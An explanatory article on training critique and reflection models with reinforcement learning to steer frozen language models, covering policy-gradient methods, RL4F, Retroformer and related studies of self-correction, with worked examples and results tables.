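# Training critique and reflection models with reinforcement learning to steer frozen language models

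## What does it mean to train a critic for a frozen model?

A critic is a language model that reads another model's attempt at a task and writes advice for the next attempt. The advice is called a critique, the model that receives it is the actor, and the actor's new attempt is a refinement. Since 2023, several research groups have trained critics with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each, and is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The actor is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while the critic is trained. In reinforcement learning, "critic" also has an older meaning, which is a network that outputs a numerical estimate of expected reward rather than written advice.

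Suppose the question is how much twelve pens cost at three for £2. The actor multiplies twelve by two and answers £24. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes that £2 buys three pens, not one, so the actor should count the groups of three first. The actor reads its old answer together with this comment, counts four groups and answers £8. A checker, meaning any procedure that decides whether an attempt is correct, compares £8 with the known answer and returns a reward of 1. A training algorithm uses this reward to update only the critic's weights, making similar comments more likely on similar attempts. If the critic had written "check your multiplication" instead, the actor might well have confirmed that twelve times two is twenty-four. The reward would then have been 0, and the algorithm would have made that kind of comment less likely.

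Researchers often train a critic instead of the actor because only the company that owns the actor can train it. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023), which trains a critic to advise agents after failed attempts, assumes that the actor runs in the cloud with weights its users cannot access, while a small critic runs on the researchers' own machines. A small critic is also cheaper to train. In *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), which trains a critic to critique single answers, the actor is GPT-3, which is more than 200 times the size of the critic. *RL4F* adds that tuning a general-purpose model for one task can disrupt its other abilities, and that tuning it for many tasks leaves its owner with many copies.

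A frozen actor must already be able to use advice. Akyürek and colleagues chose GPT-3 partly because earlier work had found that models below roughly 50 billion parameters could not act on a written critique. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used much smaller models, so they first trained an actor to follow critiques faithfully and then froze it. A "frozen" actor is therefore fixed while the critic trains, but may have been trained beforehand.

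### The objective and its gradient

Write $x$ for the task, $y$ for the actor's first attempt, $c$ for the critique and $y'$ for the refinement. The actor is a probability distribution over texts, $\pi_\theta$, with fixed weights $\theta$. The critic is another, $\pi_\phi$, with trainable weights $\phi$. Xi and colleagues state the aim as choosing $\phi$ to maximise

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y),\;\, y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,c)}\big[\,r(x,y,c,y')\,\big]$$

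averaged over tasks and first attempts. In words: sample a critique, sample a refinement that follows it, score the result, and make the average score as high as possible. In the simplest case $r$ is 1 if the refinement passes the checker and 0 if it does not.

It looks as though improving $J$ would mean differentiating through the actor, which is impossible for a model behind an interface. It doesn't. The probability of a particular critique and refinement is the product $\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x,y,c)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the second term of the sum contains no $\phi$, so its gradient is zero. The reward function contains no $\phi$ either. What remains is

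$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y,c,y')\;\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)\,\big]$$

The trainer therefore needs the log-probability that the critic gave to its own critique (a sum over the critique's tokens) and one number for the reward. It needs only text from the actor. Yao and colleagues observe that the frozen actor "can be considered as part of the environment". The critique is then a single action, and the actor and checker together form the environment that responds to it, so every standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies. The drawback is that the reward is an imprecise signal, because a whole paragraph of advice gets one number, and the actor may succeed despite bad advice or ignore good advice.

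### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Methods that follow this formula are called policy gradient methods. REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, applies it directly. It samples some critiques, multiplies the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, averages the results, and takes a step. In practice, one replaces the raw reward with the advantage $A=r-b$, where the baseline $b$ is an estimate of the reward expected on this task. A critique then becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the critique, because the probabilities of all possible critiques sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. A well-chosen baseline also makes the gradient estimates much less noisy.

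Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from John Schulman and colleagues in 2017, deals with what happens when the trainer takes several steps on one batch of samples. It tracks the ratio $\rho=\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(c\mid x,y)$ between a critique's probability now and its probability when the critic wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

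With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good critique that has already become 20% more likely no longer contributes to the update. Implementations usually apply this limit to each token separately. PPO normally gets its baseline from an extra network that predicts the reward, which is a "critic" in the older sense of a model that outputs a number. Akyürek and colleagues tried both methods in early experiments and found that PPO worked better. Yao and colleagues also use PPO.

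Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping and drops the extra network. The critic writes several critiques of the same attempt, the actor responds to each, and the group supplies its own baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A group of four for the pen question might come out like this.

| Critique | Refinement | Reward | Advantage |
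|---|---|---|---|
| £2 buys three pens, so count the groups of three | £8 | 1 | +1 |
| Check your multiplication | £24 | 0 | −1 |
| This looks right | £24 | 0 | −1 |
| The answer is £8 | £8 | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus one. The last row gives only the solution and no advice, but it gets the same reward as the first, so nothing in the gradient separates the two.

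If all four refinements are correct, the mean reward is 1, every difference from the mean is 0, and so every advantage is 0 (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The advantages are also 0 if all four fail. A task that the actor always or never solves therefore uses four critiques and four refinements but gives the critic no information about which critique was better. If only one refinement is correct, the mean is 0.25, and the critique that led to it gets an advantage of about +1.73, while each of the others gets about −0.58.

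Most of these methods add a KL penalty. Training usually begins with a warm start, in which the critic learns by imitation from example critiques. The trainer keeps a copy of that early model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x,y)}$$

from the reward. Averaged over the critic's own samples, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. (Xi and colleagues print it with the two models the other way round, for the same purpose.) If $\beta$ is large the critic barely moves. If it is zero, nothing in the objective keeps the text looking like a critique, because the checker tests only the refinement. The penalty also stays in force when all four rewards are equal, so such a group can only pull the critic back towards where it started.

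### Critiques before reinforcement learning

Written critiques of model outputs slightly predate this recipe. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. A single model learned to write, critique and refine summaries. The main purpose was to help human reviewers, who found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques.

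Saunders and colleagues also included a control called direct refinement, in which the model sees its old answer and an instruction to improve it, but no critique. Any claim about critics should be tested against this control, because if direct refinement works as well, the critique has added nothing. Their model's critiques beat direct refinement only when the experimenters sampled many and kept the good ones. Without that selection, as Akyürek and colleagues read the same results, the largest model did better with direct refinement than with its own critiques.

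Two well-known methods from 2023 use no training. *Self-Refine* uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, and repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, does something similar for agents that act over many steps. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, called a reflection, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that answered a question with two television series, "Teen Titans" and its spin-off, when only the spin-off was correct. The untrained model's reflection restated the failed steps as the new plan, and the agent repeated its mistake. Neither method trains the model that writes the feedback on whether that feedback helped. Reinforcement learning adds this training.

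Work from 2022, cited by Akyürek and colleagues, had already used reinforcement learning to generate prompt text for a language model, such as snippets or background knowledge to add to the input. Those generators condition only on $x$, while a critic also conditions on $y$. For the pen question, a prompt generator would have to anticipate that the actor might misread the price, whereas a critic can detect the misreading in the actor's answer.

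### Can a model do without a critic?

In 2023 it looked unlikely that models could reliably find and fix their own mistakes, which left room for a second model trained to help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reports experiments in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, with no outside information. On 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Earlier reports of large gains had depended on using the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, so a correct answer could never turn into a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K.

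Huang and colleagues attributed the failure to the models' inability to tell whether their reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) similarly reports that models could repair errors once they were given the error's location. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own output or in the user's message. Fourteen open models without special reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error appeared in their own output. However, most of the errors the models had really made stayed uncorrected in either position, and moving them into the user's message let the models catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. Together, these results seem to give only limited support for using a separate critic, which reads the actor's attempt as someone else's text.

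Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, often recheck their work, but *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that this seldom changes the answer. In eight such models, over 90% of the rechecks after a first candidate answer merely confirmed it. These rechecks took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. That result concerns rechecking inside one chain of thought, not a separate second pass. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested second passes by having models invent new trick questions under fixed rules. Pass rates rose from 23% to 44%, though the models knew which items had failed. When a second try also failed, it broke the same rule as before about 85% of the time. The reasoning models tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no advantage.

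Elsewhere, results have changed considerably since 2023. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that a second pass without outside feedback improved their pooled results on every benchmark. It helped most where answers are easy to check. On logic puzzles that ask for values satisfying a formula, it removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had less room to improve. It went from 97% to 100% on those puzzles and from 80.9% to 82.3% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. The study compared the second pass only with the first answer, not with other uses of the same computation.

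The most striking gains come from proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model repeatedly write a proof, list its faults and revise it, and accepted a proof only after it passed five checks. With each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. Some of that gain may come from extra thinking time, since every step gives the model a new token budget and Gemini almost always used up the first one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists several later systems that follow the same pattern. But it also lists Nomos, which reached top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by sampling and scoring in parallel, without any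 revision from feedback.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when their generator wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, repair a proof when the criticism came from outside. They then trained the generator to criticise its own proofs by rewarding honest self-assessment, judged against the verifier's assessment. After that, repeated rounds of self-checking improved its proofs.

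Revision still often makes ordinary open models less accurate. In a survey of 29 of them, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference. These counts are rough because the prompts and token limits differ between models. More usefully, Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as the share of wrong first answers times the rate at which revision fixes them, minus the share of right first answers times the rate at which revision spoils them. This identity holds regardless of who wrote the criticism, so it applies to a trained critic too. If a critic leads the actor to fix 35% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones, accuracy rises by 15 points for an actor that starts at 50% but falls by 3 points for one that starts at 95%.

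## How did RL4F train critiques that repair single answers?

RL4F first trains its critic on example critiques with supervised learning, then with PPO, using the quality of GPT-3's revised answers as the reward. The actor, which revises the answers, is code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Akyürek and colleagues built the critic from T5-large, a text-to-text model with 770 million parameters, and trained a separate critic for each of three tasks: correcting plans for everyday activities, correcting summaries, and sorting words alphabetically.

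Smaller GPT-3 models could hardly use even simple feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) tested models with feedback that named up to three offensive words to delete from a sentence, and only the 175-billion-parameter models followed it more than a negligible share of the time.

### The training loop

The warm start uses human-written critiques for plans and summaries, and critiques that a program filled in from templates for sorting. T5-large had learned from web text and was unlikely to write a critique on request, so without this stage PPO would have had few useful critiques to reinforce. Newer critics can skip this stage. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 4-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions and rewards it only for the actor's eventual success.

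PPO then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of tasks, each stored with a first attempt and a reference answer.
2. Sample a critique of each attempt. The critic sees the task and the attempt but not the reference.
3. Put the critique into a prompt with a few hand-written examples of revision, and have GPT-3 write the refinement.
4. Compare the refinement with the reference to get the reward, and subtract the KL penalty.
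5. Update the critic's weights.

In step 3, GPT-3 runs at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. The same critique of the same attempt should therefore get the same reward every time, with no randomness from sampling.

RL4F's code treats each token of a critique as an action and gives the task reward only after the last token. PPO's extra network predicts the reward from the text so far, and these predictions are used to compute a separate advantage for each token. Critiques are limited to 20 tokens for sorting, 50 for plans and 150 for summaries. The KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ started at 0.01 for plans and summaries but at 0.00001 for sorting, so the sorting critic could move away from its warm start with almost no penalty.

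### The two rewards

A plan or a summary can be good in many different wordings, so Akyürek and colleagues reward word overlap with a human-written reference. They measure it with three versions of ROUGE, a standard score for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Writing $y^*$ for the reference, the reward is their mean:

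$$r(y',y^*)=\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{ROUGE-1}+\text{ROUGE-2}+\text{ROUGE-L}\big]$$

In the planning task, GPT-3 generates a single edit that inserts, removes or reorders a step, rather than rewriting the plan. One plan for riding the bus ended with locking the front door (step 7) and riding the bus (step 8). The critique was that one has to be at the bus stop first, and GPT-3 generated the edit "Insert 'walk to the bus stop' after 8". If the reference edit were the same except for "before 8", seven of the eight words would match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L would both be 7/8. Five of the seven pairs of adjacent words would match, so ROUGE-2 would be 5/7. The reward would be about 0.82, even though GPT-3's edit puts the walk to the bus stop after the ride.

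Sorting has exactly one right answer, which allows a stricter reward:

$$r(y',y^*)=1-\frac{\mathrm{lev}(y',y^*)}{\max(|y'|,|y^*|)}$$

Here $\mathrm{lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. The vertical bars give the number of words in a list. Suppose the correct order is book, greek, house, mug. If the refinement is book, greek, house, one insertion repairs it and the longer list has four words, so the reward is $1-1/4=0.75$. If the refinement instead had all four words but with two neighbours swapped, the repair would take two edits and the reward would be 0.5. In a twelve-word list, one missing word lowers the reward by only 0.08. PPO can therefore learn from partial repairs, which a checker that returned only 0 or 1 would not reward. Average rewards also stay high even when many lists contain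 an error.

### The tasks and their data

| Task | Author of the first attempts | Warm-start critiques | Training / validation / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | An 11-billion-parameter T5 model | Human | 253 / 45 / 169 |
| Summaries | OpenAI models | Human | 14,230 / 1,150 / 2,658 |
| Sorting | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 40,000 from templates | 10,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |

The plans come from *INTERSCRIPT*, a dataset that Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) collected from paid crowd workers. Each worker compared a model's plan with a reference plan, picked the most serious mistake in the worse one, and explained it, including once in words for a five-year-old. One plan had someone ironing the shirt they were wearing, and the worker explained that the person would get burned. The full dataset has 8,466 items, but these include four forms of each of 1,553 annotations, as well as 2,026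 deliberately irrelevant comments. Akyürek and colleagues removed the irrelevant comments and used only a small subset of the rest.

The summaries come from Saunders and colleagues. Each one answers a question about a passage, such as what the setting of a short story is, and human annotators wrote a critique and an improved version of it. In these two tasks, GPT-3 revises text that other models wrote.

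For sorting, a program started with correctly sorted lists of 3 to 12 words. It left most of them intact and paired them with "The list is correctly sorted." In each of the others, it moved, replaced, added, repeated or removed a word, then paired the list with a sentence such as "The word mug is missing." RL4F used these lists only for the warm start, and PPO used GPT-3's real attempts.

Akyürek and colleagues compared RL4F with four alternatives. Direct refinement replaces the critique in the prompt with the fixed text "Improve the answer." Some examples in the prompt show answers that need no change. The supervised critic is the T5 model after its warm start and before PPO, so comparing it with RL4F isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. MemPrompt, a 2022 method, stores human critiques of earlier answers and retrieves one for the most similar task, here by keyword search. Gold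 critiques are the correct critiques from the dataset.

### Results on sorting

| Source of the critique | Exactly correct lists (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 63.7 | 0.91 |
| Direct refinement | 65.9 | 0.92 |
| MemPrompt | 57.8 | 0.89 |
| Supervised critic | 38.9 | 0.82 |
| RL4F | 66.1 | 0.92 |
| Gold critiques | 75.9 | 0.94 |

The supervised critic lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 63.7% to 38.9%, so its critiques must have led GPT-3 to spoil at least 39% of the lists it had right. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to the warm start, because the program's errors didn't resemble GPT-3's. Some of GPT-3's lists also contained several errors, while each damaged list in the warm start had only one.

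Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by 27.2 points. This is good evidence that the reward changed the critic's behaviour, but much of the improvement may have come from learning to leave correct lists alone. If the critic called every list correctly sorted and the actor then changed nothing, accuracy would be 63.7%, which would account for 24.8 of the 27.2 points. One of the paper's samples fits this explanation. The supervised critic flagged a word that was in the right place and GPT-3 moved it, while the RL4F critic correctly approved the same list. Akyürek and colleagues don't report how often each critic approved a list, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from leaving correct lists alone and how much from finding errors better.

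RL4F's trained critic gains 0.2 points over direct refinement, which uses a fixed three-word instruction. That is about two of the roughly 1,000 test lists, which could easily be chance, and the paper reports no variation between runs for this task. The instruction was therefore about as useful here as the critic.

However, specific feedback is harder to get right than this comparison suggests. When Akyürek and colleagues prompted code-davinci-002 with a few examples to criticise its own lists, as in *Self-Refine*, accuracy fell to 21.6%. When the later text-davinci-002 wrote both the critiques and the refinements, accuracy was 58.6%, still below that of the first attempts. Of the automatic methods tested that wrote specific critiques, only RL4F didn't make the lists worse.

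RL4F also fine-tuned davinci, an earlier GPT-3 model, on the same training lists, and it sorted only 55.3% correctly. The paper presents this as evidence that training a small critic works better than training the large model. The comparison is weak because davinci is a different model from code-davinci-002, which scored 63.7% without fine-tuning.

### Results on plans and summaries

These scores have no natural unit, but higher is better for all of them. BLEURT and BERTScore use neural networks to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. ROUGE appears here on a scale of 0 to 100.

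| Source of the critique | Plans: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Plans: BLEURT | Plans: BERTScore | Summaries: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Summaries: BLEURT | Summaries: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 15.8 / 0.9 / 15.5 | −1.07 | 86.97 | 54.3 / 46.0 / 50.9 | 0.09 | 93.1 |
| MemPrompt | 16.9 / 1.9 / 16.7 | −1.18 | 87.45 | 48.8 / 40.4 / 45.6 | 0.09 | 91.9 |
| Supervised critic | 19.4 / 0.5 / 18.5 | −1.02 | 86.99 | 53.2 / 46.4 / 50.7 | 0.06 | 92.9 |
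| RL4F | 22.1 / 0.9 / 21.3 | −0.92 | 87.23 | 55.1 / 48.2 / 52.6 | 0.10 | 93.6 |
| Gold critiques | 40.7 / 6.8 / 39.1 | −0.69 | 89.56 | 58.3 / 50.3 / 55.8 | 0.22 | 94.2 |

RL4F clearly outperforms direct refinement on plans. Its ROUGE-1 score, which had a standard deviation of only 0.5 over five runs, is 6.3 points higher. It is also 2.7 points above the supervised critic's score, which had a standard deviation of 1.4. These standard deviations don't account for chance in which 169 plans were in the test set, but the planning result is still much better evidence for a trained critic than the sorting result.

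The better score is harder to interpret. Direct refinement and RL4F both have a ROUGE-2 of 0.9, so RL4F's revisions share more single words with the references but hardly any phrases. Scores this low also suggest that the comparison is between proposed edits, not whole plans, since one edit to an eight-step plan would leave most of the words matching. If so, part of the gain could come from choosing the right kind of edit. MemPrompt has a higher ROUGE-2 and BERTScore because of seven test plans that Akyürek and colleagues found were copies of training plans with one concept changed, such as "food" for "noodle". MemPrompt did very well on those and poorly elsewhere. Tandon and colleagues had created some of their examples by swapping a word in this way, which probably explains the copies.

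The gain on summaries is smaller and depends on the measure. RL4F raises the average of the three ROUGE scores from 50.4 to 52.0, compared with 54.8 for gold critiques, but PPO trained the critic to raise ROUGE. On BLEURT, which was not used in training, RL4F scores 0.10, direct refinement 0.09 and gold critiques 0.22. RL4F does better on BERTScore, where it falls almost halfway between direct refinement and gold critiques.

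The ROUGE-2 scores for summaries would also be unusually high if people had written the references independently of the models, so the references are probably the annotators' improved versions of the same first attempts. If so, an unchanged first attempt would score well too. The paper doesn't report a score for the unrevised summaries, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improved them.

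### How far the actor limits the critic

On sorting, RL4F improves on the first attempts by 2.4 points, about a fifth of the 12.2-point gain from gold critiques. A better critic could close most of the remaining gap, but even gold critiques leave 24% of the lists wrong. Assuming GPT-3 left every correct list unchanged, it repaired only a third of the wrong ones when given gold critiques. Some of the unrepaired lists may have needed more than one correction, and a one-sentence critique usually describes only one error.

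In other cases, GPT-3 failed to apply correct critiques. The critic correctly identified that "injustice" had replaced "unjust" in one list, but GPT-3 returned the list unchanged. In the bus example, GPT-3 added the missing step in the wrong place. A critic trained on outcomes gets a low reward in both cases even though its critique was right, so training favours critiques that this particular actor can use.

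Newer actors have raised this limit considerably. In *RefineBench* (2025), models revised their answers over several turns, with or without explicit feedback on what to fix. Models typically started below 30%. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn and o3-mini reached 98.2% by the fifth. Without feedback, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. Smaller models still gained little from feedback. Strong actors therefore struggle mainly to find what is wrong with their answers on such tasks, so a good critic can help them more than it could help GPT-3.

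### Larger critics and repeated refinement

Akyürek and colleagues trained critics of three sizes on the planning task, from 60 million to 770 million parameters. RL4F's average ROUGE score rose substantially with size, while the supervised critic's showed no such trend. Perhaps the larger models could already write more useful critiques, but imitating 253 examples didn't bring out that ability. Three sizes on one small dataset can't establish a scaling law, and all three critics are very small by current standards.

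The sorting critic also ran for several rounds, receiving GPT-3's latest list each time. Solved lists stay in the loop, so the critic has to approve them again in every round. RL4F produced up to seven further corrections over these rounds. Repeated direct refinement produced none and occasionally scrambled a list that was already correct.

A lead of seven lists is only about 0.7 percentage points, but it is larger than the two-list lead after one round. A trained critic can signal the actor to stop, whereas the instruction to improve the answer is the same whether the list is right or wrong. Being able to stop matters more over many rounds, because an actor that introduces errors into 1% of its correct lists in each round will have spoiled almost 5% of them after five rounds if it repairs none of them.

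## How did Retroformer train reflections for agents that try again?

An agent may take many steps before it fails, and the step that caused the failure can come long before the end. Finding that step, known as credit assignment, is harder than finding a mistake in a single answer, as RL4F's critic does. Yao and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research argue that untrained models often pick the wrong step. Retroformer therefore rates each reflection by how much the agent's score changes on the next attempt, and trains the critic on these ratings.

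### How the agent tries again

The actor is GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) or GPT-4, and it works in one of three text environments. In HotPotQA, it answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In AlfWorld, it types commands to do chores in a simulated home, such as heating a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a written request. The actor's prompt follows ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats.

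As in Reflexion, a reflection on each failed attempt goes into the prompt for the next one. In Retroformer, the critic writes the reflection, giving a likely cause of the failure and a new plan in a few sentences. Reflections from earlier attempts also stay in the prompt. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the actor had three reflections about how to search for a book. It searched as they recommended and found the right page, but then answered with the author of the wrong book.

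The critic is LongChat-7B, a version of Llama that accepts 16,000 tokens of input, which leaves room for the record of a long attempt. Yao and colleagues froze its seven billion weights and trained small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, with either 0.53 million or 2.25 million parameters in total.

### The rating

Let $G_i$ be the return of attempt $i$, meaning its total reward. The rating of a reflection written after attempt $i$ is

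$$r=G_{i+1}-G_i$$

The actor runs at temperature 0, so Yao and colleagues attribute most of the change in return to the reflection.

In HotPotQA, the return is the answer's token F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that appear), after removing common words such as "and". For the question about the "Teen Titans" spin-off, the actor answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go", which leaves five words. The correct answer, "Teen Titans Go", has three words and all of them match, so precision is 3/5, recall is 1, and

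$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.6\times 1}{0.6+1}=0.75$$

A reflection that leads to a perfect second answer therefore gets a rating of only 0.25. If the actor had first named an unrelated programme, the same second answer would have earned the reflection a rating of 1. Partial credit can also reward a reflection that leads to a wrong answer. If the actor's second answer were "Teen Titans", the series the question did not ask for, precision would be 1 and recall 2/3, so the F1 would rise to 0.8 and the reflection would get a small positive rating.

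AlfWorld is simpler because the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The critic writes only after failures, so the rating is the result of the next attempt. WebShop gives partial credit for each requested feature and option and for the price limit, then multiplies the total by a score for buying the right type of product. For example, a request for deodorant might list one feature, two options and a price limit. If the actor buys the right deodorant in the wrong size, it meets three of the four conditions and scores 0.75.

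### Training from pairs of reflections

PPO does not maximise this rating directly. Yao and colleagues use it to label data, train a reward model on the labels, and then run PPO against the reward model:

1. Run the actor and the untrained critic on training tasks for up to three attempts. After each failure, sample two reflections at temperature 0.9 and let the actor retry once with each.
2. Rate both reflections, and label the higher-rated one accepted and the other rejected.
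3. Fine-tune the critic to imitate the reflections with positive ratings. This is its warm start.
4. Train a reward model to tell accepted reflections from rejected ones.
5. Train the critic with PPO, using the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

At run time, the critic generates several reflections and the reward model selects one, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. The reported scores therefore combine the effects of PPO and this selection.

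Both reflections in a pair follow the same failed attempt, so its return cancels when one compares their ratings:

$$r_1-r_2=\big(G^{(1)}_{i+1}-G_i\big)-\big(G^{(2)}_{i+1}-G_i\big)=G^{(1)}_{i+1}-G^{(2)}_{i+1}$$

The label depends only on which retry went better, so a lead of 0.05 produces the same label as a lead of 1. In the "Teen Titans" case, the successful reflection beats one that leaves the answer unchanged, and its rating of 0.25 produces the same label as a rating of 1 would. The earlier return matters only in step 3, where it determines which reflections count as positive.

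Even if PPO used the rating directly, the earlier return would only act as a baseline, because it is fixed before the critic starts writing.

The training sets were small. From 3,000 HotPotQA tasks, Yao and colleagues collected 3,383 reflections, of which 1,084 (32%) had positive ratings. They collected 523 reflections for AlfWorld and 267 for WebShop. Some pairs don't show which reflection is better. In AlfWorld, for example, two failed retries both get a rating of 0.

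Collecting the data first saves many calls to the actor. RL4F sends every critique that PPO samples to GPT-3, which is practical when a refinement is one short answer. In Retroformer, each rating requires a whole attempt with many calls, so Retroformer uses the actor only in step 1. The disadvantage is that PPO then optimises the reward model's prediction of what will help, without new attempts to correct that prediction when it is wrong.

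### Results

These are the success rates with GPT-3 as the actor and the larger set of adapters.

| Method | Retries | HotPotQA (%) | AlfWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0 | 34 | 62.69 | 33 |
| Reflexion | 1 | 42 | 76.87 | 35 |
| Reflexion | 4 | 50 | 84.33 | 35 |
| Retroformer | 1 | 48 | 97.76 | 34 |
| Retroformer | 4 | 54 | 100 | 36 |

Retroformer's introduction claims improvements of 18% on HotPotQA, 36% on AlfWorld and 4% on WebShop. Those figures are close to its leads of 20, 37 and 3 points over ReAct, which gets only one attempt, so they include the benefit of retrying. Reflexion, which also retries but uses reflections from an untrained model, beats ReAct by 16, 22 and 2 points. With its trained critic, Retroformer leads Reflexion by 4 points on HotPotQA, about 16 on AlfWorld and 1 on WebShop.

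The HotPotQA lead could easily be due to chance. The test has 100 questions, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The most favourable case for Retroformer is that it solved every question Reflexion solved, plus four more. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, all four differing results would favour the same method one time in eight. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) also used random samples of 100 questions, so its HotPotQA results have the same problem. On WebShop, the lead is a single task. Yao and colleagues suggest that written feedback may not suit WebShop, which requires a lot of exploration and precise search terms.

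On AlfWorld, by contrast, Retroformer solved all 134 tasks and Reflexion solved 113, a gap far too large to be chance. With GPT-4 as the actor, Retroformer again solved all of them and Reflexion solved 85%. However, AlfWorld has only six types of task, so a critic trained on those types could do well by learning a standard plan for each one, without getting better at diagnosing failures in general.

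It is also unclear how much of Retroformer's lead over Reflexion comes from training, because Yao and colleagues report no scores for LongChat before training. For HotPotQA, they take Reflexion's 50% from a 2023 blog post by Eric Jang and state that text-davinci-003 wrote the reflections. LongChat is much smaller than text-davinci-003, so a small trained critic did at least as well as a large untrained one. They don't name the model that wrote Reflexion's reflections in AlfWorld or WebShop.

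Retroformer also lacks a comparison with an actor that is told only that it failed and should try again, the equivalent of direct refinement. At temperature 0, an actor with an unchanged prompt would mostly repeat its failed attempt. Almost any added text could lead it to try something else, so some of the gain from retrying may have little to do with the quality of the reflections.

Yao and colleagues also trained LongChat to act by itself, using a reinforcement learning method called soft actor-critic and the same 2.25 million parameters. It solved 27% of the HotPotQA questions, 59.7% of the AlfWorld tasks and 30% of the WebShop tasks, fewer than GPT-3 solved on its first attempts. This suggests that, with a small training budget, it is better to train a model to advise a strong model than to train a weak one to act, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one method and one small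 actor.

### The agent has to know that it failed

Retroformer's agent retries only after a failure, so the whole gain comes from repairing failed attempts, and no correct answers are spoiled. The HotPotQA prompt also states that the last attempt was wrong. On HotPotQA, Reflexion repaired 16 of the 66 failed first attempts and Retroformer repaired 20. On AlfWorld, Reflexion repaired 29 of the 50 failures and Retroformer repaired all 50.

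HotPotQA can supply this signal because it has an answer key, which a real user does not have. WebShop scores each purchase against a hidden list of what the buyer wanted. A real shop has no such list, and an agent there would have to return the wrong product before trying again. The signal is more realistic in programming, where an agent can often run tests to see whether its code works.

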